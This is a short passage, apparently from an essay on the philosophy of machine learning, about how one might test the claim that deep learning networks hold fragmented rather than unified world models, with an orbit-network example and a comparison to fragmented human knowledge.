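More networks of that kind would count against the hypothesis, especially if they also used the domain's own variables. The orbit network that encoded the force would be a strong example if it also used the force when it learned new tasks about the same planets. The hypothesis would be too generous if the fragments turned out to be stored examples, because the network would then be memorising and would not understand at all.

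A single network can't refute a claim about what deep learning systems "often" or "generally" do. A fair test would choose a set of networks and tasks in advance and count how many of the networks have a unified model. The hypothesis also concerns neural networks in general, and Freeborn says that for language models one must first ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. His conditions don't require correct answers about interventions.

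People's knowledge can be fragmented too. Someone who knows that coffee cools on a table but expects stew to warm up there has knowledge that doesn't carry over to a similar case. To show that deep learning is more fractured than human understanding, researchers would have to test people and networks on the same changes and compare how often success in one case carries over to the next.
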